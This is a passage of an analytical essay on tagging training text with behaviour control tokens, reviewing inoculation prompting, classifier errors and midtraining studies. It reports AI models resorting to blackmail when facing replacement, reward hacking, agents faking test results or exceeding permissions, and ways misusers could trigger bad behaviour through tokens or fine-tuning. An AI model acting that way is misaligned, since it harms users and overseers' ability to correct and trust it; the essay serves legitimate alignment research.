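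The method works partly because next-token training raises an output's raw score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that output. Suppose the estate agent's chatbot lies about the roof 1% of the time without a special prompt and 95% of the time when told to lie. Training on a lie then raises its score about 20 times less with the prompt than without it. Because the prompt already makes the lie likely, training changes the model's general habits less. If the same examples also teach something useful, such as a new language, the model still learns it because the prompt doesn't make it more likely.

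*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training were better at preventing it afterwards. Developers can therefore test many prompts before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to produce harmful advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the model was refusing. The researchers tried ten rewordings before settling on one that asked the model to play a wicked advisor.

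Unlike these prompts, a new control token has no meaning at the start of pretraining. The model must see enough examples to connect the token with lying. Until then, the token can't account for the lies the model reads, and they presumably affect its general predictions as they would without tags.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. When Anthropic instead added the prompt to finished transcripts and fine-tuned on them, this did not prevent the misalignment, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent. This is worrying for tagging, because the labels in a tagged corpus are also added to finished text.

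### Leakage into unlabelled contexts

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that inoculated models had still learned the behaviour. The team trained models on insecure code with a prompt describing the assistant as malicious and evil. With no prompt, or with a standard one asking for helpfulness and honesty, the models behaved well. Telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back. So did telling them that they wrote insecure code, and even telling them that they wrote secure code had some effect.

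Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on innocent-looking answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, models asked their name in that format said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Most models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so unless the researchers added a prompt. Adding the inoculation prompt itself raised the rate to nearly 100%.

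Some models also gave the name when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely, and with the first prompt the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models. A second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person, worked much better. It suppressed the behaviour in every model, and only very similar wording brought it back.

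Leakage was weaker when the models trained on their own answers. In one experiment, the inoculation prompt was an instruction to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and answer everything else truthfully. The table shows how often the models later gave misaligned answers to open questions unrelated to trivia when given the same prompt again.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers with the original prompt |
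|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers with reasoning | 3.1% |

For GPT-4.1, training on its own answers also removed the misbehaviour under prompts that were merely similar or opposite in meaning. The answers with reasoning usually gave an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user had asked for one, which probably helped keep the behaviour tied to the request. DeepSeek's improvement was not all due to the reasoning, since its misbehaviour rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning but left its empty markers in place.

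Pretraining text lacks both advantages, since other people wrote it and it rarely explains why a lie appears. But a control token shares no words with ordinary prompts, so a user is less likely to trigger it by accident. The 2026 experiments also began with assistants that already had strong associations with evil characters, whereas tagged pretraining begins from random weights. None of the experiments tested control tokens, so they show that leakage is possible, but not how common it would be in a tagged model.

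Models can also connect a behaviour with cues that nobody intended as labels. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But it gave misaligned answers that had nothing to do with recipes 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

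The same could happen in a tagged corpus. If most of the insults come from one forum, the model may connect them with the forum's style as well as with the bad token. A prompt written in that style could then produce insults even after a good token. Testing only with ordinary prompts would miss this. Mixing contexts, as Castillo and colleagues do by splicing documents, should weaken such accidental connections, though nobody has tested whether it prevents this leakage.

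*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduced leakage from inoculation by leaving the inoculation prompt off a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. This also helped the model keep the wanted behaviour. Tagged corpora usually contain many clean examples already, which is a reason to expect less leakage from them. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights, and reports fewer unexpected triggers.

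### Text marked as unreliable

A model can also absorb false information from text that carries a warning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned the model on statements saying who each alias referred to, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that contradicted them.

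The model learned which string marked reliable statements. In a second round of training, it was trained on new statements, each marked with one of the two strings, but no questions, so nothing in the new data showed which statements were reliable. It still made more use of the statements with the reliable string when answering questions later. This supports the idea behind tagging, because an arbitrary marker changed how much the model learned from the text after it. The effect grew with model size and became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

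But the model still partly learned the false information marked with the unreliable string, even though ignoring it would have helped with the training questions. In the first round, it did slightly worse on questions about aliases with false statements than on questions about aliases with no statement. The researchers suspect that seeing the alias and the name together was enough for the model to connect them.

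Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried strings that were right most of the time. When the strings were accurate enough, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable string more than true statements with the unreliable one. Classifier errors could have a similar effect in a tagged corpus. A lie the classifier missed would carry the good token and might influence the model more than it would have without a label.

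The researchers couldn't explain why the model, when asked directly which name an alias stood for, did better with statements carrying a completely new string than with those carrying the reliable one. This didn't happen when they combined the two rounds of training. The experiment is also from 2023, and it concerned facts rather than conduct, so a model that learns to doubt a marked statement may not treat a marked insult the same way.

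### Asking for the bad token

Readers of Dearnaley's essay worried that people could use a bad token to request the behaviour, and the inoculation experiments give this worry some support. The original inoculation prompt made models say "Hitler" about three times as often as models trained without it.

Bayes' rule limits how much each token can raise an output's probability. If 1% of the training text carries the bad token, supplying that token can make some outputs up to 100 times as likely as before, while the good token can make an output only 1.01 times as likely. For a rare behaviour, tagging therefore gives a misuser far more additional control than it gives the developer. A strict threshold reverses this. Under the 2023 toxicity threshold, the good token could multiply an output's probability by up to 20, but the bad token could raise it by only about 5%.

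On a hosted service, the developer can remove control tokens from users' messages. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip that step, just as they can skip Safe Beam Search. Castillo and colleagues have released Mancelle-3B, so anyone who downloads it can turn each of its 844 units up as easily as down.

Supplying a bad token takes none of the data, computing power or skill that fine-tuning does. Defenders of tagging can reply that fine-tuning already makes public weights easy to misuse, so the token may give an attacker little extra. That reply is strongest for behaviours that most models will produce if asked, such as swearing, and weakest for those that are otherwise hard to obtain.

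A developer could also put the behaviour behind a password. *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that this made the password the main way to trigger the behaviour. Another technique in the paper weakened the behaviour even under the original inoculation prompt. A secret password should protect against accidents and casual misuse, but probably not much against attackers once the weights are public, since they can fine-tune the model without finding the password.

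Recontextualisation takes the opposite approach to a switch by training a model to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues generate answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model as if those answers had followed prompts that permitted it. For example, the chatbot might write a candid reply after being told to be honest with buyers, then train on that reply paired with an instruction to say whatever closes the sale.

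Applying this method to tags would mean training the model to write good text after the bad token. That should make the token much less useful to someone trying to misuse the model. But the token would no longer predict bad behaviour, so its probability would stop working as a warning, and blocking it would do little to prevent that behaviour. The developer could avoid this problem by applying the method only to a separate public copy, like the one Dearnaley suggested.

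## Which behaviours a classifier can label

A model can follow its tokens perfectly and still lie if the classifier marked some lies in the training data with the good token. How often the model repeats such lies depends on the prompt as well as on the classifier.

### How much bad text gets through

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of bad text and passes 98% of good text. If a share $b$ of the text is bad, the bad share of what passes is

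$$\frac{0.10\,b}{0.10\,b+0.98\,(1-b)}$$

On ordinary web text, $b$ might be 1%, and the formula gives $0.001/(0.001+0.9702)$, or about 0.1%. If a user writes a prompt after which 90% of the continuations in the training text would be bad, the formula gives $0.09/(0.09+0.098)$, or about 48%, for the same classifier. A model that had learned the labels perfectly would write bad text nearly half the time after this prompt, even with the good token.

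In both cases the classifier divides the odds of bad text by 9.8. That is more than enough when the odds start at 1 to 99, but not when they start at 9 to 1. To reduce bad text to 1% in the second case, the developer would need a classifier that misses only about one bad text in 900.

The calculation assumes that the error rates are the same in both contexts, and they probably aren't. If hostile prompts tend to lead to subtler bad text, the miss rate might rise to 30%, and 73% of what passes would be bad. The miss rate might instead fall to 3% if a hostile conversation makes bad text easier to recognise, and 22% of what passes would then be bad. A random sample of the corpus contains few hostile contexts, so accuracy on that sample is a poor guide to how accurate the tags will be in those contexts. The developer has to test the classifier separately on text that follows insults, scams and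 leading questions.

The tag's probability rises from 3% on ordinary text to 81% after the hostile prompt, so a developer who monitors it could end the reply at that point instead of blocking the tag and letting the model continue.

When 1% of text is bad, 69% of the text this classifier flags is harmless, and that share rises to 96% when 0.1% is bad. The model then learns to connect the token that marks bad text mostly with harmless text that looks suspicious.

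### A labeller for web text

Maini and colleagues started with a written scale to label the text for their tagging and rewriting experiments. Text that suits every audience, including children, scores 0, and mild swearing scores 1. Sarcasm, small personal insults, medical advice without a disclaimer, and passing references to politics or religion score 2. Stereotypes and brief mentions of weapons or crimes score 3, slurs and conspiracy theories score 4, and threats, hate speech and instructions for crimes score 5. The labeller gives the highest score that applies, with a short reason.

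This scale mostly measures whether a text suits a general audience, not whether anyone in it behaves badly. None of its criteria mentions lying, so the estate agent's lie, "The roof is sound", would score 0. A newspaper report of his trial for fraud would probably score 3.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to annotate a sample of web pages on the scale. They trained a text classifier with 137 million parameters on some of these annotations, adding about 9,000 toxic examples from 4chan and other collections because the web sample was mostly clean. They used the remaining annotations as the correct answers for testing. They also used Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model, to produce a second score on the same scale, and took the higher of the two scores.

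The table shows how often each labeller put a text below a threshold when GPT-4o-mini had put it at or above that threshold. The first two rows are existing tools tested for comparison.

| Labeller | Missed at a threshold of 1 | Missed at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 89.6% | 73.5% |
| Small trained classifier | 22.5% | 31.8% |
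| Qwen 2.5-7B with the written scale | 10.6% | 47.7% |
| The higher of the last two scores | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Combining the two labellers helped, but they must often miss the same texts. If their mistakes were independent, the combined miss rates would have been lower, at 2.4% and 15%.

A miss rate of 25% matters because, in the hostile context above, it would raise the share of bad text from 48% to 70%. Some of the texts missed at the higher threshold scored 1 or 2, so a developer who tagged everything from 1 upwards would catch them. The test was also small, so the true miss rate could easily be several points higher or lower. All but one of the published fractions at a threshold of 3 are multiples of 1/151, which suggests that only about 150 texts were that harmful.

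The combination was worse than the small classifier alone at giving the exact score, with an average F1 of 0.36 compared with 0.41. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a labeller finds most of the texts with a given score and rarely gives that score to others. The combination did worse partly because taking the higher score labels more safe text as unsafe.

Some of the models the researchers rejected made stranger mistakes. Llama 3.1-8B gave a 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure to an article about motorised sunglasses that opened with a joke about the sun destroying the Earth. A smaller Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for young children a 3 for illegal activity. The Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to texts that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0. They also broke the required output format about a quarter of the time. The researchers fixed this by writing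 the start of each reply, but the model then could not reason before giving a score.

All these miss rates measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which also makes mistakes. If GPT-4o-mini missed a fifth of the harmful texts and the other labellers missed the same ones, the combined miss rate at a threshold of 1 would be about 24% instead of 4.6%.

### From insults to misbehaving agents

Insults are the easiest behaviour to label. One sentence is usually enough to identify an insult, the web contains millions of examples, and most people recognise a slur. Raters probably agree less about whether sarcasm or affectionate swearing between friends counts as an insult.

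Personal data seems even easier to detect, because a program can recognise an email address or a social security number by its pattern, but deciding whether printing it does any harm is harder. Personal information disclosed without consent scores 5 on the scale from Maini's project, but a text rarely records whether the person consented. The same phone number might appear on a plumber's own website and in someone else's post urging people to harass him.

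Human writing contains many lies, but they are easiest to find when the text exposes them, as when a novel's narrator mentions a leak that a seller has hidden or a court report describes a fraud. An advertisement that hides a leak reads like an honest one. A classifier would therefore find exposed lies more often than successful ones, and the model might associate the deceit tag with the way people write about liars who get caught. Raters would also have to agree on whether tact, exaggeration and misleading omissions count as deceit.

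In *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Dearnaley recommends checking a sample to find out how many lies, and what kinds, a deceit classifier misses. At the error rates above, if 1% of sentences are lies, a checker would have to read about 97,000 sentences that the classifier had passed to find 100 missed lies. The checker would also overlook any lie that the text doesn't reveal. It might be better to test the classifier on statements that people have already investigated, such as company announcements that a court later found to be fraudulent.

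A single sentence rarely shows power-seeking. A politician may take over a party through years of meetings, favours and appointments, most of which are unremarkable on their own. History and fiction contain many examples, but raters would disagree about which ones to tag. An election campaign and a coup are both attempts to gain power, but people judge them differently because of the means used.

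Dearnaley sees some benefit in complicated definitions. He notes that a full definition of criminality would be as complex as all the world's legal codes combined. A model trained to predict a criminality tag would have to learn many of the concepts in those codes, and could then use them for other purposes. This works only if the labeller can already apply those concepts correctly.

Misconduct by AI agents includes exceeding their permissions and faking test results. A labeller can't recognise it without a record of what the agent was told and what it had already done. Deleting a file, for example, might be what the user asked for or might destroy the evidence of a mistake. Older human text contains few examples apart from science fiction, which Anthropic suspects influenced Claude's behaviour in the blackmail tests. Yet raters might agree about agents more easily than about politicians,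 because developers can write an agent's permissions down. If a log shows that the agent opened a file without permission, a program can add the tag.

Human text also has more examples of good conduct in some situations than in others. In the 2023 essay, Dearnaley points out that employees act in their employer's interests for much of the working day, so human text contains many sentences showing roughly the conduct developers want from an AI, even though hardly anyone behaves that way all the time. He expects a capable model to extrapolate from these sentences to an agent that always behaves well, but accepts that people seldom act this way for strangers when their own lives are at risk. That is probably the closest human equivalent to an AI learning that it is about to be replaced, so human text offers little guidance for this situation, in which several companies' models have resorted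 to blackmail.

### Doing something and describing it

Dearnaley's deceit tag would cover lies but not accusations of lying. His anger tag would cover descriptions of angry people as well as their words, and his tag for explicit content would not cover discussions of sex that are brief and clinical. The labeller would therefore need separate instructions for each tag.

Maini's project treated descriptions of harmful behaviour inconsistently. When the researchers tested their finished models, they told the judge not to count replies that merely analysed or discussed such behaviour. Their scale for training text has no such exception, and even a brief mention of a crime scores 3. A model trained on tags from this scale could learn to associate them with unpleasant subjects, and might then avoid discussing a massacre as well as threatening one.

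Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics and concluded that their methods did not make the models refuse more often, but they mention a modest increase in refusals in their introduction.

Lists of phrases are even worse at distinguishing description from action. To estimate how much harmful material their data contained, the researchers counted phrases in 14 categories. The self-harm list includes "suicide hotline", and the defamation list includes "defamation lawsuit", so pages that offer help or report a court case would add to the count. The researchers used these lists to describe the dataset, not to tag it, but a developer looking for a cheap labeller might be tempted to use similar lists.

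Fiction is harder to label because a villain can deceive another character without the author deceiving anyone. If the labeller leaves the villain's lies untagged, the model learns to write convincing lies under the good token. Dearnaley's plan also includes tags for whole documents, such as fiction or research, and he notes that invention counts as creativity in a story but is a worrying hallucination when the stakes are high. By combining document tags with tags for deception, a developer could allow lies in stories and block them elsewhere.

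### Sentences or documents

Scoring a whole document gives a labeller more context but can also produce more false alarms. The small classifier in Maini's project could process only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers split long texts into chunks and kept the highest score. This gives longer texts more chances to be tagged by mistake. If each harmless chunk had a 2% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless text of ten chunks would have an 18% chance.

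A labeller could instead read the whole document before marking individual sentences. If the estate agent says on page 3 that the roof is sound, and the narrator reveals the leak on page 40, the labeller can tag the earlier statement as a lie. But the model has to predict the tag from the first three pages. At best it learns how often statements like this one turn out to be lies. If estate agents in books are usually honest about roofs, the probability it assigns to the tag will hardly rise.

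### Behaviours that nobody listed

Choosing the categories in advance is difficult even for emotions, as Dearnaley has seen estimates of how many there are ranging from 6 to 90. A general "bad" tag would cover more cases, but a labeller can only assign it to things it recognises as bad.

He suggests that the developer could improve the categories after training by running the finished model on a sample of its training text and comparing where it predicts a tag with where the classifier put one. A disagreement could mean that the classifier made an error, or that the model has learned a broader pattern than the classifier was using. The comparison might reveal unusual kinds of deceit that the classifier missed, but it wouldn't create a tag for a behaviour unrelated to any on the list.

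A reader of Dearnaley's 2025 essay asked what would happen if an AI considered a plan nobody had thought of before, since it would resemble neither the tagged nor the untagged text. Dearnaley replied that large language models usually handle unfamiliar cases better than simple classifiers, though not perfectly. He proposed treating anything very unfamiliar as harmful until there is evidence that it is safe, and adding many examples of AIs being cautious in this way to the training text.

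The reader also objected that whether an action is harmful depends on how capable the AI is. Most people might trust an AI of human ability to email a politician in favour of peace, but not one that could predict the email's side effects and choose its wording to bring them about. The two emails could be identical, so a classifier given only the text would give them the same label.

### When there are no examples to label

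In the same discussion, Dearnaley and Byrnes disagree more broadly about whether labelled examples could replace RL altogether. Dearnaley, who would turn any RL rater into a labeller, argues that RL could still be necessary only if training on the labels doesn't produce an equivalent model, or if developers can't obtain the examples without RL. Byrnes chooses the second, and supports it with his example of an AI that invents a new kind of company.

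Byrnes pointed out that Amazon was the first company Jeff Bezos founded, so Bezos can't have learned to run it from many rated attempts. Byrnes thinks people learn this sort of skill partly because the brain rewards or discourages ideas as they occur. He estimates he has had about a billion ideas in his life. If an AI learned this way, people could not label its thoughts by hand, because there would be too many and an outsider could not understand them.

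Dearnaley imagined having a complete record of a founder's thoughts, emails and actions over several years. Reinforcement learning would reward the founder's successes, such as raising money or increasing sales. Under his own method, a labeller would mark passages where the founder acted less wisely or less ethically than an AI should, and might add comments on what to do instead. He and the other person in the discussion agreed that nobody could collect the full record, but Dearnaley thought a company might have its chief executive's emails and meeting transcripts.

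Alongside the Bezos example, Byrnes had invented a version of chess in which rooks and bishops can move at most four squares, and asked how anyone could quickly build a superhuman player for it without RL. Another reader, Zack, answered that a developer could take a chess program from before 2017, change the rules in its code and lower the value it assigns to rooks and bishops. The program's search through possible moves would still work. Byrnes conceded that this was probably right, but thought a modified version of Go would have made his point.

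Other work on chess gives each side some support. AlphaZero has learned several variants of chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Labelled examples can also pass on a skill very effectively once another system has it. Supervised training on positions that a strong chess engine had evaluated produced a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

Byrnes and Dearnaley were partly arguing about different claims. Byrnes said his claim was about capabilities, not alignment. Dearnaley agreed that RL makes some things easier and might be safe for mathematical proofs, where a checker could be free of exploitable flaws. He objected to using RL to align a model more intelligent than its developers. Byrnes replied that if only RL can produce such a model, a plan that rules out RL amounts to a plan not to build one.

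The lack of examples is a smaller problem for a developer who only wants to prevent a behaviour. Someone with a completely new business plan can still tell investors ordinary lies, and labelled human text contains many of those. Examples are scarce again when a new ability makes new misconduct possible. Before AI agents existed, people could only speculate about one exploiting a flaw in its own tests, so most useful examples have to come from models that have done it.

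### Old text and new outputs

Dearnaley thinks that labelling old text is much easier than grading a capable model during RL. The people who wrote the text had no reason to adapt to a classifier that did not yet exist. A labeller can also take its time and ask people for help with difficult cases, whereas a grader in online RL has to work quickly, without such help, on text that keeps changing.

This advantage is smaller than it first appears. Spammers and scammers have spent years writing text to get past filters, and some of it will probably get past a new classifier too. Anyone who knows how a developer labels web pages could also publish pages designed to receive the good token. Pretraining uses far more text than later stages (about 30 times as many tokens as all of them combined for Olmo 3), so a developer can usually use a much more careful judge for the later text.

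In a 2023 essay, Dearnaley suggests making the labeller more robust by training a second model to fool it and using that model's successes to improve it. This again trains a learner against a rater, but the learner is a separate model that is never released. He also recommends running the labelling classifiers on the finished model's outputs as a check, and warns against using their scores as an RL reward.

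A grader has an advantage over a labeller in detecting deceit and agent misconduct, because the developer controls the situation in which the model writes. Dearnaley's comparison leaves this out. If the developer gives a chatbot a report of a leaking roof and then has a buyer ask about the roof, the grader can compare the answer with the report. A test environment can also record every file an agent opens. A labeller reading an old property advertisement has no such information, and even a more intelligent labeller could not recover it from the text.

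Developers could combine the two methods by running models in environments that record the facts, then labelling the finished transcripts instead of grading them during training. The labeller would know facts such as whether the roof leaked, and the model would not be adapting to the labeller while it produced the transcripts. Developers could not use the transcripts to pretrain the model that wrote them, but they could use them in that model's later training or to pretrain its successor.

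## When labelling must happen, and whether its effect lasts

Most developers who might want behaviour tags already have a pretrained model. If tags work only when they are in the training text from the start of pretraining, these developers must pretrain again, and again for every new tag. The effect must also last through fine-tuning and RL, since nearly every commercial assistant goes through both.

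### Labels throughout, or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues tested late labelling by taking their plainly trained models after half of the 3.32 billion training tokens, and again after nine tenths. They trained these models on the remaining text with each of their five feedback methods, keeping the data in its original order. On personal data, the misalignment score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the last half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. (The text of the paper gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last of these, which would be the whole training set. The captions give 330 million.)

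The researchers describe early labelling on this task as two to three times more effective than the shorter late run, but the scores they quote give a ratio of about 1.8. They also found a significant gap for toxicity. The late runs scored worse on coding style too, but the researchers don't claim that gap is significant.

The difference was larger under hostile prompts. On personal data, the model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds of attack to become as bad as a model labelled only late in training was after one.

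Korbak and colleagues' explanation is that language models, especially large ones, resist forgetting what they have learned, so it is easier to prevent a habit than to remove it. But the amount of labelled text changed along with the timing. The model trained with labels throughout saw twice as much labelled text as the one labelled from halfway, and ten times as much as the one labelled at the end. The researchers conclude that alignment is closely tied to the amount of feedback a model receives. Starting late also meant adding two control tokens to a partly trained model's vocabulary, which temporarily made the model worse.

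The test also favoured late labelling by giving it half or a tenth of the training budget, far more than developers normally use for fine-tuning. The researchers cite an instruction-tuning project that used between 0.2% and 1.6%, and for Olmo 3 all the stages after midtraining came to 0.7%. If a tag first appeared in ordinary fine-tuning, the model would have much less text from which to learn its meaning.

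Korbak and colleagues' study doesn't show that labelling data early works better than RLHF. They tried fine-tuning with RL and a KL penalty, but left it out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI had already made RLHF work on much larger models, so the poor results may be due more to this setup, or to the models having only 124 million parameters, than to RLHF itself.

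### Tags added during fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on text with tags and one given standard pretraining, with tags introduced only during instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, the model pretrained with tags fulfilled about 8% of harmful requests, and the other fulfilled about 30%. The researchers conclude that training a model to be safe after pretraining doesn't remove the unsafe behaviour it has already learned.

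However, these two models differed in more than timing. The early-tagged model, unlike the late-tagged one, had also trained on rewritten web pages, refusals and moral education, which by themselves lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. Most of the 22-point gap could therefore come from this altered text.

The 8% also depends on Safe Beam Search, the decoding method that discards partial replies likely to lead to the tag. The next table gives attack success rates with and without this method at three stages of training.

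| Pretraining and decoding | After pretraining | After safety fine-tuning | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text, ordinary decoding | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Altered text and tags, ordinary decoding | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Altered text and tags, Safe Beam Search | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The last two rows seem to describe the same model. If so, tagging did not help under ordinary decoding, since 23.0% is no better than the 20.0% that altered text achieved alone. The rate fell to 8.3% only when the decoding method used the tag. This is how a control token should behave, but a developer who adds tags and then generates text in the usual way may gain nothing. Maini and colleagues don't say which decoding method produced the 30% for the late-tagged model, so decoding might also explain part of its disadvantage.

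One reader of Dearnaley's 2025 essay used these figures to dispute the claim that safety from pretraining is more robust. Mathematics fine-tuning brought the ordinary model back to 88% of its original attack success rate, and the altered model back to 80%, or 72% with Safe Beam Search. The reader concluded that the altered model ended up safer mainly because it had started safer, and objected to the researchers' description of its increase as "marginal". He added that ordinary safety fine-tuning had reduced the rate about 28-fold, compared with 1.5-fold for the altered text and 3.8-fold with Safe Beam Search added. Since even the ordinary model scored only 1.6% after safety fine-tuning, he suspected that the test was too easy. He was surprised that harmless mathematics could undo so much, and wondered whether the model's small size was the reason.

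Dearnaley agreed about the starting levels and called the wording debatable. He suggested that the researchers might have meant the absolute increase, which was 8.3 percentage points for the model with Safe Beam Search and 37.2 for the standard model. But he found the result persuasive because safety pretraining had the lowest rate at every stage. He put its vulnerability at a quarter to a fifth of the standard model's, and at less than half that of safety fine-tuning. He seems to have misread the table for the second comparison, because his figures for safety fine-tuning come from the middle row, which describes safety pretraining without Safe Beam Search. That ratio therefore measures the effect of the decoding method.

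Dearnaley's point is the important one for a developer who cares only about the final rate, because 8.3% is better than 38.8% whatever the reason. The reader's point matters more for timing. If early training made safety much harder to remove, the altered model should have recovered far less of its original behaviour than the ordinary one, but the difference between 72% and 88% is modest.

### Varying the starting point

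Sam and colleagues tested timing more directly, using the same kinds of data and models of the same size. They introduced the altered text at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, or after 60%, and trained a fourth model on safe text only. They ran the experiment with and without tags.

The best time to start depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning, but starting at 0% or 20% did better after mathematics fine-tuning. With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning was best at all three stages. Models that started after 20% or 60% also resisted adversarial suffixes better than the other two. These suffixes are strings of text that an algorithm optimises to make a model comply.

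Tags seem to work better for control when they are introduced early, presumably because more training strengthens the association between the tag and harmful text. For altered text without tag-based decoding, the results don't support starting as early as possible. The model that started on altered text at 60% of training had it for only 240 billion tokens, yet on some tests it was safer than the model that had it throughout, so the amount of training with altered text can't be the only factor.

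Sam and colleagues' models were trained only on safe text before the altered text was introduced, whereas Korbak's late-labelled models had already been trained on billions of tokens of untagged raw text. Sam and colleagues therefore tested when to first introduce a model to harmful subjects in a careful form. They did not test whether late tags can repair a model already trained on the raw web, which is the situation most developers face.

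Starting early did little harm in other respects. The average score across seven capability tests was 37.2% for the model that started at the beginning, 36.7% for a start at 20% and 35.6% for a start at 60%. The models that started earlier also refused fewer harmless requests.

### The cost of labelling and of changing the labels

A rough calculation shows how much a developer pays for an early start. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and simply reading a token takes two. If a labeller with $n$ parameters reads the whole corpus once, and a model with $N$ parameters then trains on it once, the size of the corpus cancels and

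$$\frac{\text{cost of labelling}}{\text{cost of pretraining}}\approx\frac{2n}{6N}=\frac{n}{3N}$$

Maini's project used two labellers, a classifier with 137 million parameters and a language model with 7 billion. Using the classifier to label all the pretraining data for a 1.7-billion-parameter model would add about 3% to the compute needed for pretraining, while using the language model would add 137%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases would be 0.14% and 7%.

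The table extends the calculation to the later stages, for a 32-billion-parameter model with the token counts given earlier for Olmo 3.

| Job | Cost as a share of one pretraining run |
|---|---|
| Label the pretraining corpus with the small classifier | 0.14% |
| Label it with the 7-billion-parameter model | 7% |
| Repeat pretraining | 100% |
| Repeat midtraining | 2.5% |
| Repeat all later stages, counting only tokens | 0.8% |

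The last figure is too low, because in RL the model has to generate answers, which then have to be scored. Post-training for the 32B Olmo reasoning model took roughly a fifth as many days as everything before it.

Changing one stage also means repeating every stage after it. Suppose the developer wants to add a tag for flattery. Adding it to the pretraining corpus means running the 7-billion-parameter labeller over the corpus again, pretraining again and repeating the later stages, which together take about 110% of the compute of a pretraining run. Adding it only to the midtraining text takes about 3.5%.

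When a policy changes, the developer can block or allow an existing tag without any training. Changing a tag's threshold requires retraining but no new labels, provided that the developer kept the scores. Tagging is therefore the method that takes the least work for changes the developer anticipated and the most for changes nobody anticipated. RLHF takes much the same work in both cases, because either kind of change requires new comparisons and another round of post-training.

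### Midtraining as a compromise

A developer who intervenes only during midtraining can try several versions on one pretrained model, without starting again from random weights. Tice and colleagues, who added stories about well-behaved AI to their training data, pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion, so each new version would repeat only one eleventh of the training. Their midtraining also reset the learning rate, lengthened the documents the model could process and added higher-quality text. Dearnaley, who followed this work closely, summarised the results as showing that intervening only during midtraining improved behaviour slightly less than intervening throughout but was much more cost-effective.

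Li and colleagues used only 41 million tokens of articles about their model spec, less than a thousandth of the amount in Tice's midtraining stage, and this greatly reduced the fine-tuning data they needed afterwards. Without the articles, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many fine-tuning examples to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many, or ten times as many if the examples included written reasoning.

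These studies added documents rather than tags. A few million tokens of clear explanation may be enough to teach a model what a company wants, but a model can learn what a new control token means only from examples.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) comes closer to tagging. The researchers taught models a new special token during midtraining, then fine-tuned them on data that included risky advice. Without the token, the midtrained models gave far fewer misaligned answers than a comparison model that had skipped the midtraining documents. Adding the token to a model's instructions raised misalignment sharply in every midtrained model, to roughly the comparison model's level, both on subjects like those in the fine-tuning data and on others.

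A token introduced after pretraining can therefore confine a behaviour that the model learns later. Like a pretraining tag, it doesn't remove the behaviour. The choice of midtraining topic mattered little to this result, and the researchers suggest that the models tied the behaviour to the token during fine-tuning. If so, a developer may not need to have tagged the pretraining corpus to contain bad behaviour learned from fine-tuning data. The result doesn't show whether a late token could also confine behaviour that the model had already learned from untagged web text.

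### What later fine-tuning can undo

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested how long the benefits of model-spec midtraining last. The researchers took two versions of Qwen3-32B released by Li's team, one with only alignment fine-tuning and one with midtraining first, and trained both on harmless reasoning text unrelated to the spec. Misbehaviour in both rose back towards the original model's level, though this took longer in the midtrained version, while their scores on a test of scientific knowledge recovered. The researchers did only one run per model, but the result agrees with the mathematics test from Maini's project that ordinary, well-intentioned training can erode safe behaviour.

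Fine-tuning towards a different behaviour works much faster. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which a model assigns ships' crews to trading runs. The model can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, a fictional set of rules for sharing the work fairly. They midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They midtrained another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the cheapest crew was always the one the charter required.

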